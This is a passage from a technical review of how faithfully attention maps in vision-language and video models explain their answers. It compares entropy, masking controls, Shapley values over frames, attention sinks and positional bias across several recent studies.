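*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for three open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. All three are small (3 to 7 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for the largest current models. A second paper by the team, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same experiment with the same figures, so the two papers amount to one study.

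For each layer, the team averaged the attention weights over all heads and all tokens of the answer. This left one weight per image patch, which they rescaled to add up to one. They then described the shape of the map with two numbers. One is spatial entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{s=1}^{S} m_s \log m_s$$

where $m_s$ is the weight of patch $s$ and $S$ is the number of patches. Entropy is zero when one patch holds all the weight and highest when every patch holds the same. With natural logarithms, the maximum for LLaVA's 576 patches is about 6.4. Mann and colleagues call a map scattered above 4.5, which is the entropy of a map spread evenly over 90 patches.

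The other measure, the secondary-component count, is the number of separate clusters among the brightest patches, minus one. The brightest patches are those holding the top 30% of the weight, and patches that share an edge belong to the same cluster. A single compact spot therefore scores 0, and three separate spots score 2.

If maps were sharper when the model answered correctly, both the component count and the entropy should be lower for correct answers. The test used 3,090 items: 1,000 from POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture; 90 open-ended questions; and 2,000 questions on counting and spatial relations. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the component count (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024).

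Pooling such different questions could hide a real relationship. Three separate spots are a good sign when the question is how many baseball players are in a picture of three, while one spot is a good sign when the question is about the dog's collar. But the two numbers were no better as predictors on POPE alone, where every question has the same form. The AUROC (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) was between 0.501 and 0.505 for the three models.

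The link between focused attention and correct answers fails in both directions. In about 15% of the wrong LLaVA answers that the team examined, the map was a single tight spot on the relevant object. In about 22% of correct answers the attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. PaliGemma's map for the collar question had one spot, on the dog, and an entropy of only 0.321, but the model answered "No" even though the dog had a collar. LLaVA's map for the baseball picture had three spots on three players, and the model answered "Four" with 92% confidence.

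However, neither entropy nor component count measures where the bright spot is. If one patch of empty wall is an attention sink with 40% of the weight, that patch alone covers the top 30%, so the map gets the best possible component count, 0, whatever the model does with the dog. The study therefore provides good evidence against treating sharpness as a sign of a correct answer, but less evidence about attention that falls on the right object.

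In a further test that did use location, the team trained a network to predict correctness from LLaVA's complete attention maps in all 32 layers (18,432 weights per question). It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. So attention contains some information about correctness, but it takes a trained network to extract, and a person looking at one averaged heatmap is unlikely to see it.

They got better results from hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from layer to layer. A simple classifier trained on the hidden state of the best layer scored 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. They trained the attention network only for LLaVA, so the two methods can be compared only on that model. There, the advantage of hidden states depended on the layer, since a linear classifier on the final layer's hidden state scored 0.620, worse than the attention network.

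The team also looked for where correct and incorrect answers separate. They converted the hidden state after each layer into scores for possible answer words, and tracked the gap between the correct word and its best competitor. At the layer where the separation peaked, the MLPs supplied 82% of the update in LLaVA, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma. A heatmap of attention weights doesn't show the MLPs' contribution or how the scores change across layers. In the collar example, the score for "Yes" rose through the first ten layers and then dropped by layer 14, but a viewer could not have seen this reversal in the sharp map.

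### Attention on the evidence behind a wrong answer

If location matters more than sharpness, a map that misses the evidence might at least be a sign that the model's answer is wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined this with a dataset where people had boxed the part of each image that holds the answer. They compared the attention per token inside and outside the boxes in each layer.

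In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers gave most of their attention to the question text, and the image's share rose with depth. In the deeper layers of several model families, tokens inside the boxes received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the model answered incorrectly. In one case, the model was shown a Logitech product and answered "nano receiver", a phrase that often appears with the brand name in text, although its deep layers attended to the right place.

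These results are averages plotted as curves, so they don't show what share of wrong answers come with a well-placed map. They also don't establish what causes the errors. A high weight on a patch of small print shows that the patch's value vector entered the sum, but that vector may not have encoded the letters legibly. Liu and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the information is present but the language part of the model overrides it or fails to use it.

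They tested this by highlighting the attended evidence. They took the attention from a few deep layers, cleaned and smoothed it, darkened the rest of the image, and asked the question again. Across eight models and four sets of questions about text in images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. For four of the models, from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 families, they used another model's attention because extracting the model's own ran into memory problems. The other four, which used their own attention, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points. Attention in these layers thus tends to fall on useful regions, but models often fail to use those regions fully. This is a problem for someone auditing a single answer, because a map that covers the right evidence can accompany a wrong answer.

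### Masking the attended region

The attended regions may still matter. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 points in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features but does not measure how reliable the answer is. The claim about reliability is well supported, but the claim about necessity lacks a control. They report no result for masking a random 30% of patches, which would probably also have lowered accuracy somewhat.

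Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, did include a random control, and their result is far more favourable to attention. They added a module to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The model writes a statement or sub-question to check against the image. The module combines the model's hidden state for this text with 32 learned query vectors, compares the results with the image tokens, and returns 32 vectors of visual information. The model then continues reasoning and answers. The attention map shows the module's weights over the image.

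The test used V* Bench, whose questions cover fine details and relative positions. Accuracy was 83.8% with the full image, 77.7% after masking random regions, and 36.5% after masking the same number of regions selected using the module's attention. Masking the attended regions lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, almost eight times as much as masking random ones.

This is strong evidence that the highlighted regions matter to the answer. It may be weaker evidence about attention in ordinary models, because this map was trained to highlight such regions. During reinforcement learning, the system received an extra reward when its final answer was correct and the module's map resembled one from SigLIP, a separate image-and-text model, for the same sub-question. The map may therefore be close to SigLIP's estimate of where the relevant object is, and hiding that object will make nearly any model less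 accurate. A useful control would be to mask the regions that SigLIP picks by itself. If accuracy fell just as far, the original test would show that the map finds the relevant object, but little about this module in particular.

The questions differ too. The answer to a question about a small detail may lie in a few patches, so hiding them removes the information the model needs. A yes-or-no question about a common object is easier to answer from the rest of the scene, and a guess is right about half the time. Mann and colleagues also averaged all the heads in each layer of models that were not trained to produce useful maps, while Zhu and colleagues tested one module designed to select visual evidence.

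The two studies are compatible, however, because they measured different things. The correlation of 0.001 is between a map's sharpness and the answer's correctness, while the drop of 47.3 points came from hiding part of the image. Hiding the dog could easily change the answer about its collar, even if a sharp map of the dog doesn't indicate that the answer was right. Nobody has yet reported whether the sharpness of the module's maps predicts its errors.

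### A masking test with ordinary attention and a control

*AnswerMap* (2026) comes closer to settling how well ordinary attention performs, because it combines newer models, untrained maps and random controls. Its main model is Qwen3-VL-4B. The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly, divided each image into an 8-by-8 grid, turned the eight cells with the most attention grey, asked again, and counted how many answers changed.

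On TextVQA, where the answer usually depends on text in a photo, masking the cells selected by attention changed 18.8% of the answers, and masking random cells changed 8.2%. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations, the figures were 3.0% for attention and 4.5% for random cells, so the attended cells mattered no more than random ones. These results are for the layer that best located objects in a separate trial. With attention rollout, masking changed 9.5% of the answers on TextVQA and 3.4% on GQA.

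| Model and map | Effect of hiding attended regions | Effect of hiding random regions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, own attention | accuracy −8.2 points | none reported |
| PaliGemma-3B, own attention | accuracy −11.3 points | none reported |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with trained module, V* Bench | accuracy −47.3 points | accuracy −6.1 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, best attention layer, TextVQA | 18.8% of correct answers change | 8.2% change |
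| Qwen3-VL-4B, best attention layer, GQA | 3.0% of correct answers change | 4.5% change |

Other maps did much better on the same questions. The later method of Chefer and colleagues, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, changed 36.8% of answers on TextVQA and 17.1% on GQA. Occlusion, which greys out one cell at a time and records the effect on the output, changed 48.8% and 18.2%. The images therefore contained regions that the answers depended on, but raw attention identified them poorly.

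The highest figures, 53.4% and 22.4%, belong to the method that the paper introduces. It needs no attention weights, so its output is a saliency map. The researchers cut the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips and showed the model each strip alone, asking whether the thing in question is in it. They then multiplied the probabilities of "yes":

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

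If the model gives the third row a probability of 0.9 and the fifth column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets their product, 0.72. The whole map takes 16 queries. The method also has a built-in error. If one truck is at top left and another at bottom right, the other two corners get high scores even though they are empty, because their rows and columns each contain a truck.

The researchers measured the effect of masking on the full image, so the result shows that the cells are important to the model's answer about that image, though not how they affect it. The 16 answers about strips could not show this alone, since the model may process strips and the full image differently.

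In a second test, the researchers asked the model to point at an object and checked whether the map was bright at that point. The score is the probability that the map is brighter at the cell containing that point than at a random cell. The strip method scored 0.824, while the best attention layer scored 0.380, which is worse than chance. Attention scored 0.634 on the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, so the result depends heavily on the model. Pointing is also a separate output from answering a question, and the model may not use the same regions for both.

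The strip map also gave some indication of whether an answer was right, which attention sharpness could not do for Mann and colleagues. On POPE, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 4,006 times that an object was present, and 223 of these answers were wrong. The highest value in the strip map separated the correct answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. This is probably because strip probabilities can all be low when the object is absent, whereas the weights in an attention map add up to one whatever the picture shows.

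Hiding the brightest region of the strip map reversed 69.5% of the false "yes" answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region. Something in the brightest region seems to have prompted many of these errors, perhaps an object that resembles the one in the question. This doesn't quite fit the researchers' interpretation that the false answers aren't based on any part of the image.

### Stray bright patches and how to remove them

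*AnswerMap* attributes attention's below-chance score to sinks, patches that have nothing to do with the question but receive much of the weight, so the map barely changes when the question does. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) had earlier described a closely related problem. It traced bright specks in attention maps to outlier tokens, a small share of patch tokens with much longer vectors than the rest. These tokens tend to appear in large models, over uniform background where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show. They carry less information about their own patch than other tokens do and more about the whole image, which the model seems to store in them.

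To fix this, they added registers, a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, which the model can use for storage instead of patch tokens. Models trained with registers produce smoother attention maps with far fewer specks.

Outlier tokens make both heatmaps and masking tests harder to interpret. A bright speck on the sky may mark a token that contributes to the output, but with information about the whole image. Hiding the sky's pixels would then have little effect, since the model can gather the same information in another token. Registers make heatmaps cleaner but do less to make them easier to interpret, because some of the attention now goes to the register tokens, which a heatmap over the image doesn't show.

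Analysts working with existing models usually filter the map instead. Liu and colleagues compare each patch with the eight around it. If its weight is more than ten times the highest weight among those neighbours, they treat it as noise and replace it with the neighbours' average. Without this step, the share of exactly correct answers in their highlighting experiment fell from 73.4% to 70.9%. Leaving out the smoothing step lowered it more, by 5.1 points, so part of the method's benefit comes from how the highlighting looks.

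Ayyar and colleagues, whose version of rollout keeps each head separate, use almost the opposite rule. For each head, they calculate the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the combined weights and keep only values of at least $\mu + K\sigma$, for a chosen $K$. They reason that rare, high values carry the most information. They then add up the heads, giving more influence to those with higher peaks. An isolated sink has a rare, high value, which this rule keeps and Liu and colleagues' rule removes. Neither rule measures what the patch contributes to the output, so both rest on a guess about what an informative map looks like.

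The gain from this statistical filtering depends on the images. It improved masking scores slightly on photos of Mexican buildings but made almost no difference on SALICON, a set of busier scenes. On SALICON, the deletion score was 0.323 with filtering and 0.324 with plain rollout, and the insertion score was 0.518 with filtering and 0.517 with plain rollout. Multiplying the attention by class gradients before filtering lowered the deletion score for the buildings from 0.323 to 0.282. This was a larger improvement than the filter had made, and it is consistent with the breast MRI results.

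Choosing which layers and heads to use is another way to clean up a map, and it can change the result a lot. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attention averaged over all layers matched the human evidence boxes with an AUROC of 0.685. When Liu and colleagues used about 100 examples with boxes to pick the best tenth of the layers, and also applied their filter, the AUROC rose to 0.852. For the 32-billion-parameter version, it rose from 0.570 to 0.791. *AnswerMap* cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who report that only a few heads are good at locating objects, but its own attention tests use a selected layer rather than selected heads. Selecting heads might have produced higher scores.

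However, picking the layers whose maps best match human boxes selects for plausibility. The resulting map will tend to cover the region a person would consider relevant, even when the model's answer depended on something else. Selecting heads by their effect on the output avoids this problem. Mann and colleagues did this by ranking heads by their direct contribution to the answer's score. Features of these heads' attention explained at most 0.8% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. For PaliGemma they explained 8%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28, which is weak but clearly stronger than the averaged maps suggested.

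### Masking tests have flaws of their own

The squares used to hide a region are themselves unusual inputs, and the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues shows how much this can distort a masking test. The scores reported earlier came from attention masking, which removes a patch from the attention computation but leaves its pixels unchanged. The researchers also ran the test with black squares, white squares, and squares filled with the scan's darkest value. The black and white values were far outside the range of the test scans. As before, a lower score means a better map.

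| Ranking of patches | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black squares, all the methods scored about the same as a random ranking, and HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored slightly worse. With attention masking, the same maps were clearly better than random. The black squares probably disrupted the classifier so badly that it hardly mattered which patches they covered. The random ranking's score of 0.355 supports this, since it is close to the one third expected from a three-class model with no information. Someone who ran only the black-square test might have concluded that none of these maps reflects the model's decisions.

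The order of the two best methods also changes with the fill, but by so little that it could be chance. Grad-CAM and gradient-weighted rollout tie under attention masking, and the latter does better if one counts only the first 30% of the steps (0.110 against 0.117). Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking as the most principled choice, but it requires access to the model's internals and measures the effect of removing the token rather than the pixels. For an outlier token that stores information about the whole image, removing the token and removing its pixels could give quite different results.

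The fill doesn't always matter so much. When *AnswerMap* blurred the cells instead of turning them grey, masking by attention changed 19.3% of answers instead of 18.8%, and masking by the strip map changed 54.0% instead of 53.4%. The grey squares are therefore unlikely to explain attention's poor result in that experiment. Small masks on ordinary photos may be less disruptive than black squares spreading over a medical scan.

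Masking tests can also mislead when the model can get the answer from more than one source. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) tested the question "Is there a tennis racket?" by ranking the patches with a human-drawn box around the object and deleting them in that order. The model's confidence hardly fell. They explain that the question's wording and what the model has learned about language can be enough to support the answer. A masking test would then give a bad score even to a map that marks the racket perfectly.

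The model may use the racket but be able to rely on the text when the racket is masked, in which case the map's bad score is misleading. Or the model may not use the racket at all, in which case the box is plausible but unfaithful, and the bad score is correct. Masking only the image can't distinguish these two cases. The same problem occurs within an image when another region supplies the same evidence. *AnswerMap* cites Song and colleagues (2026) for the finding that often no single attended region is necessary.

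Ky and colleagues propose to hide the top-ranked patches and the top-ranked words, separately and together, and to combine the model's confidence $f$ in the four cases:

$$\text{synergy} = f_{\text{both hidden}} - f_{\text{image hidden}} - f_{\text{text hidden}} + f_{\text{nothing hidden}}$$

They calculate this while hiding growing shares of the patches and words, and again while restoring them, then average the results into a score they call synergistic faithfulness. If the model needs both the patches and the words, its confidence is 1 with nothing hidden and 0 when either or both are hidden, so the synergy is 1. But if either one is enough, the sum is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. A map that correctly identifies redundant evidence would therefore get the worst possible score. The measure is useful for finding evidence that works only in combination, such as a word and the object it refers to, but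 it doesn't solve the problem of judging a map when the image and the text are each enough.

On three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, AttnLRP scored best on this measure, with an estimated effect of 0.029, compared with 0.008 for two methods designed for vision-language models. The paper counts AttnLRP as an attention-based method, but AttnLRP also takes account of the value vectors and the MLPs, so its success is little evidence that maps of the raw attention weights are good explanations.

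Rankings of methods also change from one network to the next. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight image classifiers by how often a map's brightest pixel fell inside a box around the object. The rankings for different classifiers had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between a convolutional network and a transformer with a simplified form of attention was 0.17. The choice of measure also mattered. On one transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest pixel was inside the box for every image, but only 51% of the map's total brightness fell on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. Both measures concern plausibility, since they compare the map with an object and not with the model's output.

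The benchmark also measured how much each map changes when the image changes slightly. Attention rollout was the most stable method on the plain vision transformer, scoring 0.090 compared with 0.926 for AttnLRP (lower is more stable). Stability matters because a heatmap can be altered while the prediction stays the same. But a method that produces similar maps for every image would also score well, which may be why rollout does so despite locating objects poorly.

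## Testing weights over video frames by removing frames

Removing a frame from a video is harder to interpret than masking a patch of an image. Frames repeat much of their neighbours' content, and they also have an order and a spacing. Deleting a frame closes the gap and makes the action look faster, replacing it with a black frame adds a flash, and replacing it with a copy of the previous frame freezes the motion and then makes it jump. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing content or one of these side effects.

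Most video models accept only a fixed number of frames, so a tester who removes frames has to replace them with something. In *MoCKEFA*, Wijayasingha (2026) removed a random group of adjacent frames from each video and measured how far the model's internal representation of the video moved. On UCF-101 clips, the average distance was about 0.009 with copies of neighbouring frames as replacements and 0.012 with black frames. A smaller distance is only partly an advantage, since a neighbouring frame may still show much of what the tester meant to remove. Interpolating the missing frames would make this worse, because a good interpolation program can estimate where a moving ball was and draw it back in.

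### Dividing the score among the frames

Removing one frame at a time is misleading when frames are redundant. Suppose a basketball clip has one frame of dribbling and two nearly identical frames of the shot. The model gives "basketball" a score of 0.2 from the dribble alone, 0.6 from one or both shot frames alone, and 0.8 from the dribble plus at least one shot frame. Removing either shot frame from the full clip leaves the score at 0.8, because the other remains. A tester would conclude that only the dribble matters, although the shot supplies three quarters of the score.

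Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by testing every combination of frames. Imagine adding the frames to an empty clip one at a time, in every possible order, while each keeps its proper place in the video. A frame's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq X \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

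Here $X$ is the set of all $n$ frames, $f(S)$ is the score from the frames in $S$ alone, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the frames in $S$ come before frame $i$. In half of the six possible orders, the first shot frame joins before the second and adds 0.6. In the other half it adds nothing, so its value is 0.3.

| Frame | Score lost when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
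| Dribble | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shot, first frame | 0 | 0.3 |
| Shot, second frame | 0 | 0.3 |

The values always add up to the score of the full clip minus the score of an empty one, and frames that contribute equally to every combination get equal values. But similar frames still split the credit between them. If the clip had six near-identical frames of the shot, each would get 0.1, and the curve would peak at the dribble.

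Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, applied Shapley values to two action-recognition models. TSN averages scores from separate frames, while TRN compares frames with one another. To avoid filling the gaps left by removed frames, Price and Damen trained a small network for each clip length from one to eight frames and averaged their outputs, so that a shortened clip was a normal input. However, as *MoCKEFA* points out, the values then describe this combined model instead of the original. Neither TSN nor TRN uses attention weights, so the results show how much frames contribute to an output but do not test attention.

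On Something-Something-V2, four of the eight frames, on average, lowered TRN's score for the correct class. TRN kept its accuracy even with six frames removed, starting with the least helpful. This overstates what a user could achieve, because the frames were ranked using the correct class, which a user wouldn't know. Still, an attention curve could not have shown that any frames lowered the score. *READ* (2026) similarly reports that masking lower-ranked frames could improve classification in newer video models that carry information forward in a running summary instead of using attention.

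Price and Damen also compared Shapley values with two gradient-based rankings. The correlations were 0.85 and 0.89 for TSN but only 0.60 and 0.56 for TRN, so the choice of method matters more when a model relates frames to one another. In TRN, frames in the middle of the clip had higher values on average than frames at the edges, but this varied with the action. For "plugging something into something", the late frames mattered most, because they rule out the similar class in which the person pulls the plug straight out again. A peak at a particular position can therefore come from the action itself, and distinguishing this from a bias of the model requires a control.

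*MoCKEFA* deals with diluted credit by grouping frames before dividing the score. The method starts with the first two frames and finds the one that can replace both with the least effect on the model's lead for its top class over the next three classes. It keeps extending the group until the effect passes a threshold, then starts a new group. Each group has one keyframe, and the method assigns Shapley values to the groups. In the basketball clip, all the shot frames would form one group with a value of 0.6.

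Wijayasingha tested this on R3D, a convolutional network, with 3,783 clips from UCF-101, and on V-JEPA 2, a transformer, with 1,044 clips from Something-Something-V2. R3D predicted the same class for 98% of clips when given an average of 3.7 keyframes, repeated to fill the original length. V-JEPA 2 kept its prediction for 91% of clips with 6.4 keyframes and for 97% with 11.9. It probably needed more keyframes because the actions in Something-Something-V2 depend more on motion.

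The removal test on V-JEPA 2 removed keyframes one by one, starting with the most important, and measured the area under the model's confidence curve (lower is better). Group values scored 0.340, Shapley values for single frames 0.380, a random order 0.460 and Grad-CAM 0.477. Part of the group values' advantage comes from the test's design, since it removes the same groups that the method scored. The model was also often more confident on the keyframe videos than on the original video, and the attributions were worse in those cases.

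### Ranking frames by attention

Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, tested attention in a similar way on V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, the divided-attention transformer of Bertasius and colleagues. The test ranked frames by their attention weights, averaged over heads and over positions in the frame. It then added frames in order of rank, filled each gap with the nearest earlier frame, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. In this test, a larger area under the probability curve is better.

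| Order of adding frames | V-JEPA 2 | TimeSformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.468 | 0.385 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.511 | 0.410 |
| Random | 0.572 | 0.460 |
| Shapley values (estimated from samples) | 0.573 | 0.463 |
| Backward selection | 0.783 | 0.657 |

Attention did worse than a random order on both models, so the top few frames on an attention curve are a poor summary of the information the models' predictions depend on. The attended frames may still be relevant. If the highest weights fall on adjacent frames, the first few frames added all show the same moment, while a random order spreads them across the clip. The weak result for Shapley values, which also spread credit over near-duplicates, suggests that something like this happened.

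Backward selection repeatedly removes the frame whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. It unsurprisingly scored best in a test close to what it optimises. After the method had found one small set of frames sufficient for the prediction, Wijayasingha hid those frames, ran the search again and often found another sufficient set in the same video. When this happens, there is no single answer to which frames the model needed, and a curve with one peak doesn't show the alternatives.

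### The most attended frame can depend on its position

An attention curve may also peak at a frame because of the frame's position in the sequence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, studied this in models that answer questions about videos. They took eight evenly spaced frames from each video and averaged the raw attention scores over all heads and all text tokens after the video. They then applied a softmax, summed the results within each frame and averaged over layers. Because they averaged over heads and tokens before the softmax, the curve isn't exactly the average of the weights the model used. They call the frame with the highest total the anchor frame.

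Across videos, the anchor frame was consistently near the start in Video-LLaVA and near the end in LLaVA-NeXT-Video. Video-LLaVA's anchor received about 75% of the attention that went to frames. When the researchers replaced the anchor frame with a black one before the model encoded the video, attention still peaked at that position. The same happened with 16 frames instead of eight.

To see whether the anchor frame helped, the researchers let LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B encode every frame normally, then blocked attention to one frame's tokens in all but the first layer of the language model. The questions came from VideoHallucer, a benchmark that tests whether a model reports things that aren't in the video.

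| Frame blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 27.12% |
| Anchor frame | 29.29% |
| Random frame | 26.61% |
| Frame 4, not an anchor | 25.30% |

Accuracy rose when the model lost its most attended frame and fell when it lost a different one. The differences are small, and the study gives no margins of error. It also measures accuracy, whereas a test of faithfulness would count how many answers changed. The anchor frame might have a large influence that is mostly harmful. Blocking it also frees its share of the weight for other frames, as removing the dribble did in the earlier three-frame example. The experiment therefore shows that a high weight doesn't make a frame useful, but it doesn't show that the frame has no effect.

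The finding is also less clear-cut outside these two models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B processes frames in pairs, and the researchers blacked out one pair after another from the beginning. The weights tended to peak on either the first pair that still showed something or the last pair, so the position of the peak depended partly on content. InternVL3.5-8B also gave more weight to frames near the beginning and end.

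Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute many of the models' errors to this concentration, and tried to fix it by raising the attention scores of all frames in the later layers, with an extra increase for neglected frames. On two parts of VideoHallucer, the two changes together raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 21.3% to 43.2% and cut the anchor's share of attention from 75% to 20%. Raising all frames' scores without the extra increase gave 37.6% accuracy and left the anchor with 56% of attention, while raising only the neglected frames' scores gave 28.6% and left it with 49%. The second change alone thus spread attention more evenly but gave lower accuracy than the first. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model rely more on the video as a whole and less on the text, rather than from evening out attention among frames.

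The same bias affects a common way of speeding up video models, which is to keep only the image tokens with the most attention. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ShaRP*, found that in early layers this mostly keeps tokens from the final frames. They attribute this to a common method of encoding position, which tends to lower the attention score between tokens that are far apart. The question comes after the video, so the last frames are closest to it. *HIPPO* (2026) found a marked position bias in every video-language model it examined. Position bias can also appear in models' answers, where *Video-LevelGauge* (2025) found that it largely persisted whether the test clips had two, six or eight frames.

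### Correcting the curve with a blank video

Running a model on a blank video helps estimate the bias, because any peak in the attention curve cannot come from the content. Xia and colleagues ran their models on all-black frames and subtracted a multiple of the resulting scores from the scores for the real video. Attention was then spread more evenly over time and fell more often on the moments relevant to the question.

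Du, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, developed a correction of this kind and measured its benefit. They asked models for the start and end times of an event in a video. Attention from the question to the frames often peaked both at the true event and at the very beginning of the video. When they set every pixel to zero and asked the same question, the early peak remained, which marks it as an attention sink.

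Their correction compares the two curves frame by frame:

$$s(j) = \max\left(a^{+}_j \log \frac{a^{+}_j}{a^{-}_j},\; 0\right)$$

where $a^{+}_j$ is frame $j$'s share of attention in the real video and $a^{-}_j$ its share in the blank one, after smoothing. An opening frame with a share of 0.40 in both gets 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. A frame with 0.30 in the real video and 0.10 in the blank one gets 0.30 × log 3, or about 0.33. The division removes the bias, and multiplying by $a^{+}_j$ keeps a frame with almost no attention from ranking high just because it had even less in the blank video.

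The researchers then turned the corrected curve into an interval. If the model's first answer looked unreliable, they cut the video down to this interval and asked again. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true intervals, divided by the total time that the two cover together, averaged over questions and multiplied by 100. For Qwen3-VL-8B the results were:

| Benchmark | Model's first answer | With uncorrected curve | With corrected curve |
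|---|---|---|---|
| QVHighlights | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Charades | 48.2 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| ActivityNet | 46.9 | 47.5 | 48.2 |

The correction itself added 0.7 to 1.5 points, more than half of the total gain on each benchmark. These are averages over all questions, including the 83% to 91% for which the model kept its first answer, so the effect on the remaining questions was much larger. Showing the model a shorter clip also gives it more tokens per frame, but most of the gain remained when the researchers held that number constant.

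These results come from five heads, chosen from hundreds because blocking them hurt the model's timing most on 500 labelled examples. On QVHighlights, the same procedure scored 57.5 with all heads and 58.3 with five random heads, both below the 59.4 of the model's first answers. A blank-video correction therefore doesn't fix curves that average every head, which people often draw.

Even the curve from the best heads locates the event only roughly. Its interval scored 51.7 on QVHighlights when used directly as the answer. For questions that the model first got badly wrong, the interval covered nearly the whole event 98% of the time, but it also took up 57% of the video on average, which makes the high coverage less impressive. Du, Duan and colleagues do not compare it with a random interval of the same length. They also show a failure in which the true event received almost no attention and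 both the curve and the answer pointed to a more eye-catching segment.

The correction may also remove something that influenced the answer. In one video, a man films himself between 78 and 89 seconds. The question's attention peaked there, but the answer tokens' attention went mostly to the opening frame, and the model answered 0 to 2 seconds. Discounting the opening peak makes sense for finding the event, but probably not for explaining the error, because the peak may be part of the cause. Pushing the answer tokens' attention back towards the interval where the question's attention peaked, without changing the video, raised the QVHighlights score from 59.4 to 60.9, so attention at that stage evidently affects the output.

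### Frames behind right and wrong answers

*APPO* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model attends to different frames when it answers the same question correctly and incorrectly, as it should if attention to the right frames led to right answers. The test used NExT-GQA, a set of video questions with labels for the moments that contain the answer. The model focused on the same frames for correct and incorrect answers in 20.1% of cases. The focus differed by less than three seconds in another 23.5%, and by more than fifteen seconds in 12.8%.

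The researchers conclude that attention can distinguish the key frames in most cases, and they use it to guide training. But the comparison lacks a baseline. The most attended frames might also differ by a few seconds between two correct answers with different wording, and without knowing how often that happens, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to correctness. The 20.1% is easier to interpret, because for those questions a person looking at the most attended frames could not have told the right answer from the wrong one.

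### Controls for a curve over frames

A raw curve shows how attention weights were distributed, for example that certain heads put most of their attention on the third frame while the model processed the question. Without a control, it doesn't show that something in the third frame attracted that attention. A corrected curve is better evidence of that, and with well-chosen heads it can also suggest where in the video to look for an event. Neither curve shows that the answer depended on the frame. Testing that still requires masking whole stretches of video.

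The blank video is the control that needs the least compute, since it takes only one extra run of the model. It works only if the bias falls in the same place in real videos, and the Qwen2.5-VL result gives some reason to doubt that. If a video opens with two seconds of black, the early peak may move to the first visible frame. The blank-video curve is low there, so the correction would not remove the peak.

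Shuffling the frames tests the same thing with real pictures. If the peak moves with a frame, the frame's content caused it; if the peak stays at the start, the position did. The test works best on questions that don't depend on frame order. In *Moment-Video* (2026), shuffling cut the accuracy of Qwen 3.6-27B on counting questions from 21.4% to 11.0%, but barely changed it when the model only had to notice whether an event was visible (28.9% before, 29.6% after). Across three models, shuffling lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.9 points, and removing the frames that showed the crucial event lowered it by 7.7 to 15.0.

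Shuffling can also reveal that a model ignores frame order. In *INFACT* (2026), several open models gave the same answers after the frames were shuffled or reversed, even to questions whose correct answer depends on the order. A peak in such a model's curve might indicate which frame it used, but the curve is not evidence that the model followed a sequence of events.

Sampling more frames shows whether a peak belongs to a moment in the video or to a position in the input. When the number of frames doubles, a peak caused by a real event should stay at the same second, while a sink may stay on the first frame, even though that frame now covers less time. Summing the weights over equal stretches of time makes the two curves comparable, because otherwise extra frames of the same moment split its attention and make the peak look lower. In *INFACT*, 16 frames already gave most of the accuracy improvement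 available from 32, so a peak that disappears between those two settings probably had little to do with how well the model answered.

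## Spatial and temporal explanations compared on the same models

A clip of someone picking up a cup, played backwards, looks like someone putting it down. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, point out that two such clips contain identical spatial data and differ only in their direction in time. Suppose a network encodes three frames separately and pools them with attention weights:

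| Frame | Weight | Place in "pick up" | Place in "put down" |
|---|---|---|---|
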